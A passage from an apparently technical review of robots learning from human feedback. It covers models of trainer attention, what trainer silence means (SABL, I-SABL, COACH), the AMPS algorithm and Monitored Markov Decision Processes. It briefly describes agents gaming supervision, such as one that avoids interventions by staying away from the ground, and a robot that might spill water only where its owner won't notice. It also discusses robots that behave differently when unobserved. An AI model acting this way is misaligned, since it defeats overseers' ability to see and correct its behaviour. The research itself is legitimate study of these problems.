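Careless presses make both silences and presses weaker evidence of whether the trainer is paying attention. If an absent trainer still presses a button on 20% of actions, three silences lower the probability of attention to 0.17 instead of 0.10. A press raises it from 0.8 to 0.93 instead of to 1, because an absent trainer could also have pressed the button.

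Finally, the formula assumes that the trainer was either watching or away for the whole run. After ten silent actions, it gives a chance of about 1 in 40,000 that the trainer is watching, even though a trainer who left to wash a pan might well be back by then.

### Attention that comes in spells

A hidden Markov model removes this last assumption. It treats attention as a hidden state that tends to persist from one action to the next but can change at any point. If a trainer who is watching one action has a 95% chance of watching the next, and one who is away has a 20% chance of coming back for the next, spells of attention last 20 actions on average and lapses last five. The trainer is therefore watching 80% of the time, as before.

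The robot updates its estimate in two steps. Before each action, it allows for a switch. If p is the probability that the trainer was watching the last action, the probability that they will watch the next one is

q = 0.95 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

If the trainer is then silent, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

new p = 0.3 × q / (0.3 × q + 1 − q)

Starting from q = 0.8, the probability of attention falls to 0.55, 0.32 and 0.19 after one, two and three silent actions. It falls more slowly than before because the trainer may have returned in the meantime, and it never drops below about 0.10, however long the silence lasts. Recent marks also raise the estimate. If the trainer responds to one action and is silent on the next, the probability of attention is still 0.85.

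The model can also use later feedback to re-estimate whether the trainer was watching an earlier action. Suppose the trainer marks one action, is silent on the second and marks the third. The silence is unlikely to be a lapse in attention, because the trainer would have had to stop watching and start again within a single action. The probability that they were watching the second action is 0.96. This estimate comes too late to help the robot choose that action, but it helps the robot interpret the silence.

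Other signals fit into the same calculation. Say a camera finds the trainer at the table during 95% of the actions they watch and 30% of those they miss. Starting again from 0.8, a silent action with the trainer at the table leaves the probability of attention at 0.79, because the two signals almost cancel out. If nobody is at the table, it falls to 0.08. (This assumes that, once the robot knows whether the trainer is attending, their position says nothing more about whether they will respond.)

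The best-developed precedent for such a model comes from neuroscience. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or right of a screen. Mice sometimes get even easy trials wrong, and the standard explanation treats these errors as independent lapses of attention. Ashwood and colleagues instead fitted a hidden Markov model in which the mouse could follow a different rule in each state. Each rule gave the probability of choosing "right" based on the strength and side of the pattern, a fixed bias, the mouse's previous choice and the side of the previous pattern.

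They settled on three states. In one, called engaged, choices depended heavily on the pattern. In the other two, the mouse mostly favoured the left or the right whatever was on the screen. One example mouse was correct on 90% of trials when engaged and on about 60% in the biased states. The engaged state typically lasted 24 trials, and the others 12 or 13. Independent lapses on 20% of trials would last 1.25 trials on average. The median mouse was engaged 69% of the time, and in 83% of sessions the mouse changed state at least once within 90 trials.

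The three-state model predicted new choices better than the coin-toss model for every mouse. It also outperformed a model in which the mouse's strategy drifted gradually, which suggests that engagement switches on and off. Although the three-state model used only the choices, its states matched other behaviour. For example, the slowest responses tended to come from the biased states.

Other papers have since used this approach. *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals* uses a simpler version, with one engaged and one disengaged state. The mice in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* could lick left, lick right or not respond, which is similar to a trainer's choice between "good", "bad" and silence. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* examines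 what makes the states change. A similar extension could model trainers as more likely to lapse when the robot is behaving predictably, as people who used *Attune* described.

All four of these studies concern decisions about sights or sounds, and none involves a person training an agent. The robot bartender's developers came somewhat closer by using a hidden Markov model to recognise whether people acting as customers were attending to the bartender, reading the menu or talking to each other, among other states. The model identified 83% of the states correctly, but counting the extra states it wrongly inserted lowered its accuracy to 66%.

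The method will probably work less well on trainers than on mice, mainly because the experimenters knew the right answer on every trial and could see when a mouse's choices stopped following it. A learning agent doesn't know which of its actions are right, so it can't easily check whether a trainer's feedback follows the quality of its behaviour. It has to rely mostly on how often the feedback arrives.

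Silence may also be weaker evidence of inattention than the calculations above assume. In a second experiment that Ashwood and colleagues analysed, mice failed to respond on 21% of trials, and these failures were only 3.2% more common when the mice were disengaged.

The human data are discouraging as well. When Ashwood and colleagues applied the model to 27 people comparing patterns of moving dots, it described 24 of them better than the coin-toss model. But people were fairly engaged in both of the states it found, which differed mainly in which answer they favoured. Applied to a trainer, the model might separate a generous mood from a strict one and miss the lapses in attention altogether. However, the participants were in a laboratory and probably had fewer distractions than a trainer with chores to do.

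### How sure the robot needs to be

The methods above produce a probability, but a robot holding a plate has to either try the new shelf or not. The threshold depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the trainer is watching. Assuming attention is wrong with probability 1 − p, and assuming a lapse is wrong with probability p. The robot should therefore assume attention only if

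(1 − p) × (cost of wrongly assuming attention) < p × (cost of wrongly assuming a lapse)

which means that p has to be greater than

(cost of wrongly assuming attention) / (sum of the two costs)

If wrongly assuming the trainer is watching is nine times as bad as wrongly assuming they aren't, because the robot might drop a plate with nobody there to stop it, the threshold is 0.9. With a plastic cup, the two errors might be about equally bad, and the threshold would be 0.5.

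A threshold of 0.9 makes the robot in the earlier example very cautious. It expects its trainer to be watching 80% of the time, which is below the threshold, so without further evidence it acts as if the trainer is not watching. Just after a mark, the chance that the trainer will watch the next action is 0.95, so the robot can try the plate. After one silence, the chance for the following action falls to 0.84 and the robot plays safe again. An attentive trainer is silent on 30% of actions, so the robot will often hold back unnecessarily, but that is the right trade-off for the losses assumed here.

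The robot needs a different threshold for each of its two uses of the estimate, because mistakes have different consequences in each. When it interprets a silence, it may learn from an opinion the trainer never had if it wrongly assumes attention, or ignore a real opinion if it wrongly assumes a lapse. Neither mistake breaks a plate, and the robot can wait for later marks before it decides, as it did with the silence between two marks.

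All of this requires the detector's probabilities to be roughly right. Suppose it reports a 0.95 probability that the trainer is watching, but the trainer is watching in only 70% of such cases. If the penalty is nine for wrongly assuming attention and one for wrongly assuming a lapse, the average penalty is 2.7 for assuming attention and 0.7 for assuming a lapse. The robot therefore makes the worse choice by assuming attention whenever the detector reports 0.95. Designers can check the probabilities by recording new sessions, having someone label when the trainer was watching, and comparing those labels with the detector's reports.

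## What silence means

Even if a robot knew that its trainer was watching, it would still have to work out what it means when an action gets no response. A dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong if its trainer rewards good behaviour and ignores the rest. But a pupil whose driving instructor speaks only to correct mistakes can take silence as approval.

An agent that records silence as zero misses this difference. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that zero is better than the −1 for a punishment, so perhaps the agent should repeat the action, but worse than the +1 for a reward, so perhaps it should try something else. The experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* suggest that people use feedback to comment on an action rather than as a quantity for the learner to maximise. If so, the agent needs to know when a particular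 trainer chooses to comment.

### A model of when trainers respond

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model the trainer's response in two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability e. Then the trainer decides whether to respond. After an action they judge right, they stay silent with probability mu+ and otherwise praise it. After an action they judge wrong, they stay silent with probability mu− and otherwise punish it. This gives three possible responses to each kind of action:

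| Response | Probability after a right action | Probability after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − e)(1 − mu+) | e(1 − mu+) |
| Punishment | e(1 − mu−) | (1 − e)(1 − mu−) |
| Silence | (1 − e)mu+ + e × mu− | e × mu+ + (1 − e)mu− |

A trainer who praises right actions and mostly ignores wrong ones might have e = 0.05, mu+ = 0.1 and mu− = 0.9. A right action then gets praise 85.5% of the time, silence 14% and punishment 0.5%. A wrong action gets silence 86% of the time, punishment 9.5% and praise 4.5%. Silence is therefore 6.1 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one.

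For this trainer, praise is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. The ratio is (1 − e)/e for any values of mu+ and mu−, which matches policy shaping with C = 1 − e. The trainer's habits, mu+ and mu−, change only the meaning of silence. Five silences from this trainer are about as strong evidence as three explicit marks.

If mu+ and mu− are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so the agent can ignore it. Policy shaping assumes the two are equal. So does *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which simulates skipped feedback as labels missing at random.

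### Learning when the strategy is known

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. The simpler one, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), requires the designer to supply e, mu+ and mu−. For each situation, SABL stores the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants. After each response or silence, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that response or silence if that action were the right one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It then takes the most probable action.

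In the main task, an animated dog has to run up, down, left or right to chase away a rat. Suppose the rat comes from the right and the trainer behaves as in the example above. The agent starts by giving each direction a 25% chance of being correct. The dog runs left, the trainer stays silent, and the estimate for left falls to 5%. The dog then runs up, the trainer is silent again, and the two untried directions rise to 43% each. When the dog runs right and gets praise, right rises to 93%. An agent that ignored silence would have learned nothing from the first two attempts.

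A wrong assumption about the trainer can make the agent learn the wrong action. If the agent thinks that this trainer punishes mistakes and ignores good actions, with mu+ and mu− swapped, the first silence raises the probability it assigns to left from 25% to 67%, and a second raises it to 93%. The dog keeps running left because the trainer punishes only about one wrong move in ten, too rarely to outweigh the silences.

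Loftin and colleagues measured this in a simulated grid world, where the agent had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. A balanced trainer responded to most right and wrong actions, a reward-focused trainer mostly ignored wrong ones, and a punishment-focused trainer mostly ignored right ones. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the policy. "Failed" means the agent did not learn the policy in most runs.

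| Simulated trainer | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused | I-SABL (infers the strategy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 67 | 66 | 44 |
| Reward-focused | 153 | 65 | Failed | 69 |
| Punishment-focused | 191 | Failed | 51 | 76 |

The balanced version, which ignores silence, was slow but safe. With a punishment-focused trainer, SABL needed only about 11 explicit marks when it had the right strategy, because it learned mainly from the trainer's silences.

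### Inferring the strategy

The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates mu+ and mu− during training. It starts by treating every combination of the two as equally likely, then gives more weight to the combinations that best explain the feedback so far. For each situation, it chooses the action with the highest score:

score = A × (praise − punishment) + B × silences

The terms count how many times the trainer gave each response to that action. A is the logarithm of (1 − e)/e. B is the logarithm of the silence ratio, which is the probability of silence after a right action divided by the probability of silence after a wrong one, averaged over the possible strategies. For the trainer in the example, A is 2.94 and B is −1.81, so each silence is evidence against the action. For a trainer who ignores good actions, B would be positive.

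The agent needs to know which actions were right to estimate the trainer's strategy, and needs the strategy to work out which actions were right. I-SABL therefore uses expectation maximisation. It starts with a random guess at the policy, estimates the strategy from it, uses that strategy to improve the policy, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing. Without any explicit feedback, the agent could not tell whether silence meant approval or disapproval. But if the trainer praises the dog for running right in some situations and says nothing when it runs elsewhere, the agent can infer that silence is a bad sign and apply this to situations where it has had no praise yet.

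### The strategies people use

Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train the dog online. Rats arrived every two seconds from 12 points around the screen, and the volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers counted a trainer as balanced if they responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones, and defined the other strategies in the same way. Of 227 sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive, meaning the trainer rarely responded.

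The share of reward-focused sessions was large partly because many volunteers came from dog-training forums. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. Showing the agent as a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog made no significant difference. Punishment-focused trainers were very rare in both groups, so an agent that has to guess what silence means should probably not take it as approval.

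Silence from a balanced trainer can still be informative, because the categories are broad. For example, a trainer who stays silent after 10% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones counts as balanced, but with e = 0.05, silence is 3.3 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one.

In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. This version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence, which means its advantage came from treating marks as evidence. The evidence about silence comes from the second study, in which I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and balanced SABL in 23%. The two were equally fast at getting half or three-quarters of the task right, and I-SABL pulled ahead only later, once it had enough marks to infer the trainer's strategy.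 The study was small, with 26 people completing at least one session, and most of them were reward-focused, which favours I-SABL.

### Telling people how the agent will read their silence

A designer could avoid the guesswork by telling trainers what their silence will mean. Cederborg and colleagues tried this with the 26 people who judged their Pac-Man videos. Everyone first judged two videos without instructions about silence. The researchers then told 13 people that silence would mean Pac-Man had made no mistake. This group could stay silent when Pac-Man played reasonably well, and was to press "correct" only when sure it had made the best move. The researchers told the other 13 that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and that they should press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the same videos again, mirrored so they looked new.

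Policy shaping agents learned from each set of feedback. Their average scores over 1,000 games were:

| Feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated trainer did worse than most people because it accounted for only one way to win and marked down good moves from other strategies. Telling people that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful, probably because they stopped praising acceptable moves and an agent learning only from the marks lost that information. Tiredness can't fully explain the drop, since the other group also judged the videos twice and its scores hardly fell. The narrow confidence intervals come from repeated learning runs on each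 person's feedback, so they understate how much the scores would vary with different people.

Cederborg and colleagues then changed how the agent interpreted silence. Treating silence as "good" improved learning on both boards. It worked better than treating silence as "bad", even when people had been told that silence would mean "bad".

This result suggests that people are silent when they approve, but it may also reflect the quality of the filmed moves, which Cederborg and colleagues warn were better than random. The experimenters had played the games themselves and won some, whereas a random player almost always dies. If a silence counts as one positive mark, policy shaping with C = 0.7 raises a filmed move's probability of being good from 0.5 to 0.7, while a move that nobody filmed stays at 0.5. The agent therefore tends to copy a fairly good player, whatever the trainer thought. Cederborg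 and colleagues found that marking every filmed move "good" worked better than marking every one "bad", which fits this explanation.

The same bias would hide lapses in the trainer's attention. If a trainer looked away during a good move, reading their silence as approval would help the agent even though the trainer had no opinion of the move. Videos of a poor player would be a better test, because copying the player would then hurt the agent's performance.

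### Silence from a supervisor

Silence matters even more for robots that learn from corrections, where a person steps in only to prevent or fix a mistake. Many learning methods treat the lack of a correction as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people, who each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and could push the arm to correct it. Without correction, a weak robot would have placed 16 shapes correctly and a competent one 48. People failed to correct 11% of the weak robot's mistakes and 3% of the competent robot's. They also corrected 2% of the weak robot's good placements and 10% of the competent robot's.

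At these rates, a person watching the weak robot leaves about 5 mistakes and 16 good placements uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected placements are mistakes. For the competent robot, the share is about 1%. Wang and colleagues report 4% for the weak robot and 7% for the competent one, and advise designers to trust silence less when the robot is competent. Those shares do not follow from their other figures, which imply that designers should trust silence less when the robot is weak.

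People may have given the weak robot the benefit of the doubt and waited too long to step in. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so fatigue is an unlikely cause.

A supervisor's silence may also mean only that things are going well enough. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising simulated robots tended to intervene when progress stalled. An agent that learns only to avoid interventions can exploit this standard. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. The agent could have avoided being stopped by landing properly, but it learned to stay away from the ground instead.

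If the supervisor stopped every action that differed from the best one, silence would identify the right policy. If the supervisor objects to only one bad action, many policies remain possible, and most of them may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues therefore keep the agent close to an earlier policy that already contains some knowledge of the task, and change its behavior mainly where the supervisor intervenes. *MILE* (2025) instead models how a person decides whether to intervene, and learns from steps both with and without interventions.

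### Adding lapses to the model

Loftin and colleagues' model assumes that the trainer sees every action. Adding lapses is fairly simple, though what follows is a derivation from their model and not a result they report. Let w be the probability that the trainer is watching a given action, and assume that a trainer who isn't watching never responds. The probability of silence is then

(1 − w) + w × (probability of silence if watching)

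For the reward-focused trainer above, silence follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones when the trainer is always watching (w = 1), so it is 6.1 times as likely after a wrong action. This ratio falls to 2.8 at w = 0.8 and to 1.6 at w = 0.5, where silence follows 57% of right actions and 93% of wrong ones. Marks become rarer as w falls, but praise is still 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. At w = 0.5, it therefore takes six silences to provide as much evidence as one mark.

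An agent that ignores lapses in the trainer's attention will be far too confident in what it infers from silence. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that a placement is right, tries it three times, and gets no response. If it assumes that this trainer is always watching, the probability falls to 0.4%. If it accounts for the trainer watching only half the time, the probability falls to 19%. If the attempts were also so close together that the trainer saw either all of them or none, the probability falls only to 38%, about the same as after a single silence.

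I-SABL can handle independent lapses in attention without modeling them. A trainer with mu+ = 0.1 and mu− = 0.9 who watches half the time produces the same feedback as one who always watches and has mu+ = 0.55 and mu− = 0.95. The algorithm will estimate those values and weight silence correctly. However, the version Loftin and colleagues used in the grid world considered only three fixed strategies, with values of 0.1 and 0.9, so it could not make this adjustment.

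Spells of attention and inattention are harder to handle because a single pair of values describes only the trainer's average behaviour. The robot could instead set w to its current estimate of the chance that the trainer is watching. Just after a mark, there might be a 95% chance that the trainer is watching the next action, and silence would then be 4.7 times as likely if that action is wrong as if it is right. At a 30% chance, the ratio would be 1.3.

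A robot can also use silence to estimate whether the trainer was watching, but it should take into account how good its own action was. If the trainer watches half the time and says nothing after an action the robot already knows is right, there is only a 12% chance that the trainer was watching. After an action the robot knows is wrong, the chance is 46%, because this trainer usually ignores mistakes.

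Lapses were probably uncommon in Loftin and colleagues' sessions. Trainers were inactive in only 3 of the 227 sessions, meaning they responded to fewer than half of the right actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones. The half-attentive trainer above would also count as inactive. But the researchers included a session only if the volunteer pressed a button to end it. In the first study, only 71 of 126 people completed a session, so the data may leave out people who stopped paying attention.

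### Praise that fades on purpose

The meaning of a trainer's silence can also change during training. One of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers rewarded every correct move at first, then only some as the dog improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. This trainer's silence at first indicated a mistake, but gradually came to mean very little. Another volunteer started punishing mistakes once the dog had "learned" the task, which would make silence a sign of approval. I-SABL assumes that a trainer's strategy stays fixed. This was roughly true in 85% of the first study's sessions, where the volunteer's strategy fell into the same category in both halves of the session.

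MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that fading praise can be a sensible way to teach. They propose that trainers compare an action with what the agent usually does. The measure they use is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action, and V(s) is the average value of the agent's current behaviour in that state. Suppose that putting a plate on the shelf is worth 1 and putting it in the rack is worth 0.6. If the robot chooses each half the time, its average is 0.8, so the feedback should be +0.2 for the shelf and −0.2 for the rack. Once it chooses the shelf 90% of the time, the average is 0.96, so the feedback should be only +0.04 for the shelf but −0.36 for the rack. As the robot learns, it should get less praise for choosing the shelf and more blame for choosing the rack.

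One experiment tested whether feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. People online trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest path that avoided certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

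This is good evidence that people judge an action against the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence about silence, because participants rated every step and had no chance to stop paying attention. MacGlashan and colleagues say that fatigue could also explain why trainers give less feedback over time.

COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) treats each reward or punishment as an estimate of the action's advantage. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH is therefore safe when silence means the trainer is satisfied or absent, but it learns nothing from silence meant as feedback. It also copes when a trainer gives less praise over time. When a trainer gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still and later just one, TAMER lowered its predicted reward for staying still and the robot moved off. With COACH, even one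 small reward strengthens the behaviour. One of its developers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

### Telling satisfaction from inattention

A trainer's response to the learner's mistakes is the clearest sign of whether silence means satisfaction or inattention. A satisfied trainer stops praising good actions but still objects to bad ones, while an inattentive trainer misses both. Loftin and colleagues use mu+ for the probability of silence after a good action and mu- for the probability of silence after a bad one. Satisfaction raises only mu+, while lapses in attention make both appear to rise.

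Suppose a trainer used to respond to 90% of all actions and now responds to only 30% of the good ones. A trainer who is satisfied should still punish about 90% of mistakes, while one who is watching only a third of the time will punish about 30%. Leaving aside errors of judgement, an unpunished mistake is therefore seven times as likely if the trainer is inattentive (70% against 10%). Two unpunished mistakes would be strong evidence of inattention if lapses were independent, but weaker evidence if both fell within the same period of inattention.

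The total amount of punishment isn't enough for this test, because an improving agent makes fewer mistakes and so receives less punishment. The agent has to estimate how often the trainer punishes a mistake, which is difficult when it makes few mistakes and may not recognise them.

An agent could check whether its trainer is watching by making deliberate mistakes where they would do little harm. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had Tetris agents choose worse moves when feedback became less frequent. Across all trainers, this did not significantly change how often they gave feedback. Those who had trained their agents well gave feedback slightly more often, but the difference was only marginally significant. A trainer's failure to react to a deliberate mistake is therefore weak evidence that they have stopped watching.

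The test works poorly for reward-focused trainers, who ignore most mistakes even when they are watching. For them, the robot could compare familiar actions with new ones. A satisfied trainer may stop praising the robot for putting away cups, but should still praise it the first time it puts a plate in the right place. An absent trainer will be silent about both. But the robot doesn't yet know where the plate belongs, so silence could also mean that it chose the wrong place. A camera pointed at the trainer would help the robot tell whether the trainer is watching.

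## How an agent should act when nobody is watching

A robot that has estimated whether its trainer is watching can use the estimate to choose its next action. An untested action is most useful when someone can judge it and step in if it goes wrong. When the robot is alone, it gets no feedback on the action and may break something. Attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore makes the robot save untested actions for when the trainer is watching.

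### The AMPS rule

AMPS keeps the Q-values from ordinary policy shaping, along with its formula for turning net feedback into a probability. It adds two lists for each state. The seen list contains the actions the robot has taken there while the trainer was watching. The approved list contains the actions that received more positive than negative feedback.

While the trainer is watching, the robot has a 50% chance at each step of picking an action that is not on the seen list, so the trainer can judge something new. Otherwise it picks an approved action, which should take it to a better part of the task. While nobody is watching, it picks only approved actions. If several actions qualify, the robot chooses among them using policy shaping's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If none qualifies, it uses ordinary policy shaping and considers every action.

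Suppose the robot is holding a plate and has four places to put it. The trainer has praised the lower rack once and marked the edge of the counter as bad once, but has never seen the robot use the upper shelf or the cupboard. The Q-values are 1.0 for the counter and the shelf and 0.5 for the rack and the cupboard. With a temperature of 0.5 and C = 0.9, the robot chooses each place with these probabilities:

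| Place | Trainer's view | Policy shaping | AMPS, watched | AMPS, unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rack | Approved | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Edge of counter | Rejected | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Upper shelf | Not seen | 45% | 37% | 0% |
| Cupboard | Not seen | 16% | 13% | 0% |

Policy shaping gives each action the same probability whether or not anyone is watching, so a robot on its own would put the plate somewhere untested 61% of the time. With AMPS, the robot puts the plate somewhere untested half the time when someone is watching and never when it is alone.

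Later in training, while the trainer is watching, AMPS explores more than policy shaping does. If the rack's Q-value has risen to 3 and the trainer has praised it three times, policy shaping chooses the rack 99% of the time and an untested place 1% of the time. AMPS still tries an untested place half the time. The extra exploration wastes little time even if the rack is the best choice, because one watched attempt puts an action on the seen list. After trying the shelf and the cupboard once each, the robot has no unseen actions left in this state.

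If the trainer watches an action and says nothing, the action still goes on the seen list. The robot rarely returns to it because it is neither unseen nor approved. A trainer who comments only on mistakes would leave the approved list almost empty, and when that trainer was away, the robot would behave much as it does under ordinary policy shaping. AMPS therefore works best with trainers who give praise, as most participants in Loftin and colleagues' studies did.

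### The simulation

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested AMPS on a simulated robot that had to push a cup to a goal on the edge of a table. They divided the table into a 6-by-8 grid. The robot could push the cup one square in any of four directions, or declare its position final. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 125 if the cup fell off the table, and lost 1 for other moves. Without feedback, an agent learns to avoid the edges because the cup might fall, so a trainer can help by guiding it towards the goal.

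The simulated trainer approved pushes towards the goal and disapproved of pushes away from it. It responded to 90% of actions while attentive and to none while inattentive. The table shows the total reward collected over 100 episodes (the area under the learning curve), averaged over 100 runs of each method. In the top row, the trainer was attentive for two sessions of ten episodes.

| Trainer's attention | AMPS | Policy shaping | Gain from AMPS |
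|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 episodes | 7,024 | 4,878 | 44% |
| Half the time | 6,854 | 5,441 | 26% |
| Always | 6,832 | 6,446 | 6% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The gain shrinks as attention increases because policy shaping improves while AMPS scores about the same. AMPS with 20 attended episodes did better than policy shaping with constant attention, so some of its advantage comes from something other than coping with absence. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues accept that policy shaping might match AMPS under constant attention if it explored more aggressively.

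The task also suits AMPS unusually well. Every push that this trainer approves brings the cup one square closer to the goal, so a robot that makes only approved pushes takes a shortest route. In most tasks, a series of individually approved actions would not be a complete solution.

The study also compared AMPS only with policy shaping that ignores attention. A robot could use policy shaping while watched and take its most probable action while alone. Like AMPS, it would explore less when unsupervised, but it would not use an approved list. Comparing AMPS with this simpler method would show how much the list contributes.

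Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe the unwatched behaviour as safer, citing its higher reward. That reward includes a large penalty when a cup falls, but they do not report how many cups fell.

### The study with people

The researchers then had people train a real robot arm on the same task. Fourteen people took part, but robot or human error spoiled four sessions, so the analysis covers ten. Each person trained a robot that used either AMPS or policy shaping. The robot announced the direction of each push, and participants clicked "good" or "bad" afterward. They gave feedback for ten episodes, filled in a survey behind a curtain for five, returned for four, and left the robot alone for the last one.

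Over these 20 episodes, the average area was −127 for AMPS and −181 for policy shaping. The difference was not significant (p = 0.79), and the standard deviation was more than six times as large among AMPS participants as among policy shaping participants. The robot was alone for only six episodes, so AMPS had little opportunity to help.

To estimate the longer-term effect, the researchers saved what each robot had learned and continued its training in the simulator up to episode 150, with no further attention from the trainer. They ran this continuation 100 times per participant. AMPS scored 14% higher than policy shaping (11,491 versus 10,103), but this difference is also not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.085). Repeating the runs does not increase the number of participants, and a study with ten participants can detect only very large differences.

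The participants' marks closely matched the simulated trainer's, which makes the simulation a more believable model of people who are watching. The match is less informative about people who are half-watching, because nobody behind the curtain could see the robot or press a button.

### When the lists are wrong

In both experiments, the researchers set the periods of attention in advance, so the robot never had to detect them. A real detector will make mistakes. If it wrongly reported attention 10% of the time the robot was alone, up to 5% of the robot's unwatched actions would be deliberate experiments. The robot would also wrongly put those actions on the seen list and would be less likely to try them when the trainer returned.

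If the detector wrongly reports that nobody is watching, the robot repeats approved actions and wastes the trainer's attention. This mistake is usually the less serious one, which is why the earlier plate example uses a threshold of 0.9. If the robot waited for a mark before adding an action to the seen list, it would avoid false entries, but it would keep repeating untested actions in front of a trainer who rarely responds.

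Whenever the simulated trainer's attention lapsed, it gave no feedback. With a trainer who presses buttons carelessly instead, AMPS could do worse than ordinary policy shaping. A single careless "good" is enough to put an action on the approved list, and if it is the only action there, the robot will take it every time it is alone in that state. If the action pushes the cup off the table, the robot loses 125 points and lowers the action's Q-value, but it does the same thing next time because it uses Q-values only to choose between approved actions. Only further feedback can take an action off the list. Under policy shaping, the falling Q-value would eventually outweigh the careless "good".

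A designer could reduce this risk by requiring a net feedback of two or three, from different sessions, before the robot treats an action as approved. But the trainer would then have to give more feedback before the robot could do anything useful alone.

The approved list may also be empty. The participants in the robot study gave between 47 and 88 marks each, while the grid had 48 squares with five possible actions in each, or 240 combinations. Even without repeats, each participant could have marked at most 37% of them. This matters little if the robot stays on a familiar route, but a robot in a home keeps encountering new situations.

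Suppose a robot that has only handled cups picks up its first plate while the trainer is out. It has no approved action for plates, so it falls back on policy shaping, which is ordinary trial and error when there is no feedback. AMPS therefore gives no protection in completely unfamiliar states, where the robot probably needs it most. Stopping to wait for the trainer would be safer, if the task allows it.

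Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead use actions that people have approved in similar states. Sarraf and Short (2024) tested this with a simulated trainer on a 7 by 7 grid in a student report, *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping*. They found that this method earned more reward than AMPS over 15 runs.

### Behaviour that the trainer never sees

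A more general objection applies to any robot that behaves differently when it is alone. Feedback covers only what the trainer watched, so it may provide little information about what the robot does the rest of the time. A trainer could be entirely satisfied with what they see and still strongly object to what the robot does after they leave.

AMPS handles this objection reasonably well, because the robot experiments in front of the trainer, who sees the bad experiments too. When the robot is alone, apart from the fallback, it takes only actions that the trainer has already seen, judged in the same state and mostly liked.

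This reply holds only if the state includes everything that matters. If the robot's description of the kitchen includes the position of each cup but not whether a toddler is standing under the counter, approval the trainer gave when no toddler was there will carry over to when one is. A trainer may also approve an action only because they are there to help. They might be happy for the robot to slide a glass along the edge of the counter while they are close enough to catch it, but AMPS would treat their "good" as permission to do it in an empty house.

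AMPS also assumes that the robot keeps receiving the ordinary reward after the trainer leaves. In the cup-pushing task, the robot loses 125 points for a fall whether or not anyone sees it. But a person is often the only source of reward, or the robot depends on sensors that cover only part of the house. The robot then has to take into account a reward that it cannot observe.

### Rewards that exist but are hidden

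The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent sees the reward after every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends this model to cases where the agent sometimes doesn't see the reward.

One example is a household robot that spills water on the floor. If the owner is at home, the robot gets negative feedback. If the owner is out, it gets none, but the spill is just as undesirable. Treating the owner's later complaints about wet floors as delayed feedback may not solve this, because the water may dry before the owner comes home, or the robot may learn to spill it only where the owner won't notice.

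A Monitored Markov Decision Process therefore has two parts. The environment contains the task itself and produces a reward after every action. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward, and has its own states, actions and rewards. For example, the monitor's state could be the room the owner is in, its action could be to call the owner over, and its reward could be a small penalty for taking up their time. At each step, the agent chooses an environment action and a monitor action together. Its goal is to maximise

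the sum over all steps t of γ^(t−1) × (environment reward + monitor reward)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The environment reward is included in this sum at every step, even when the agent receives only a symbol meaning "not observed". Hiding from the owner therefore does nothing to improve the robot's true score.

### Why an unseen reward is not zero

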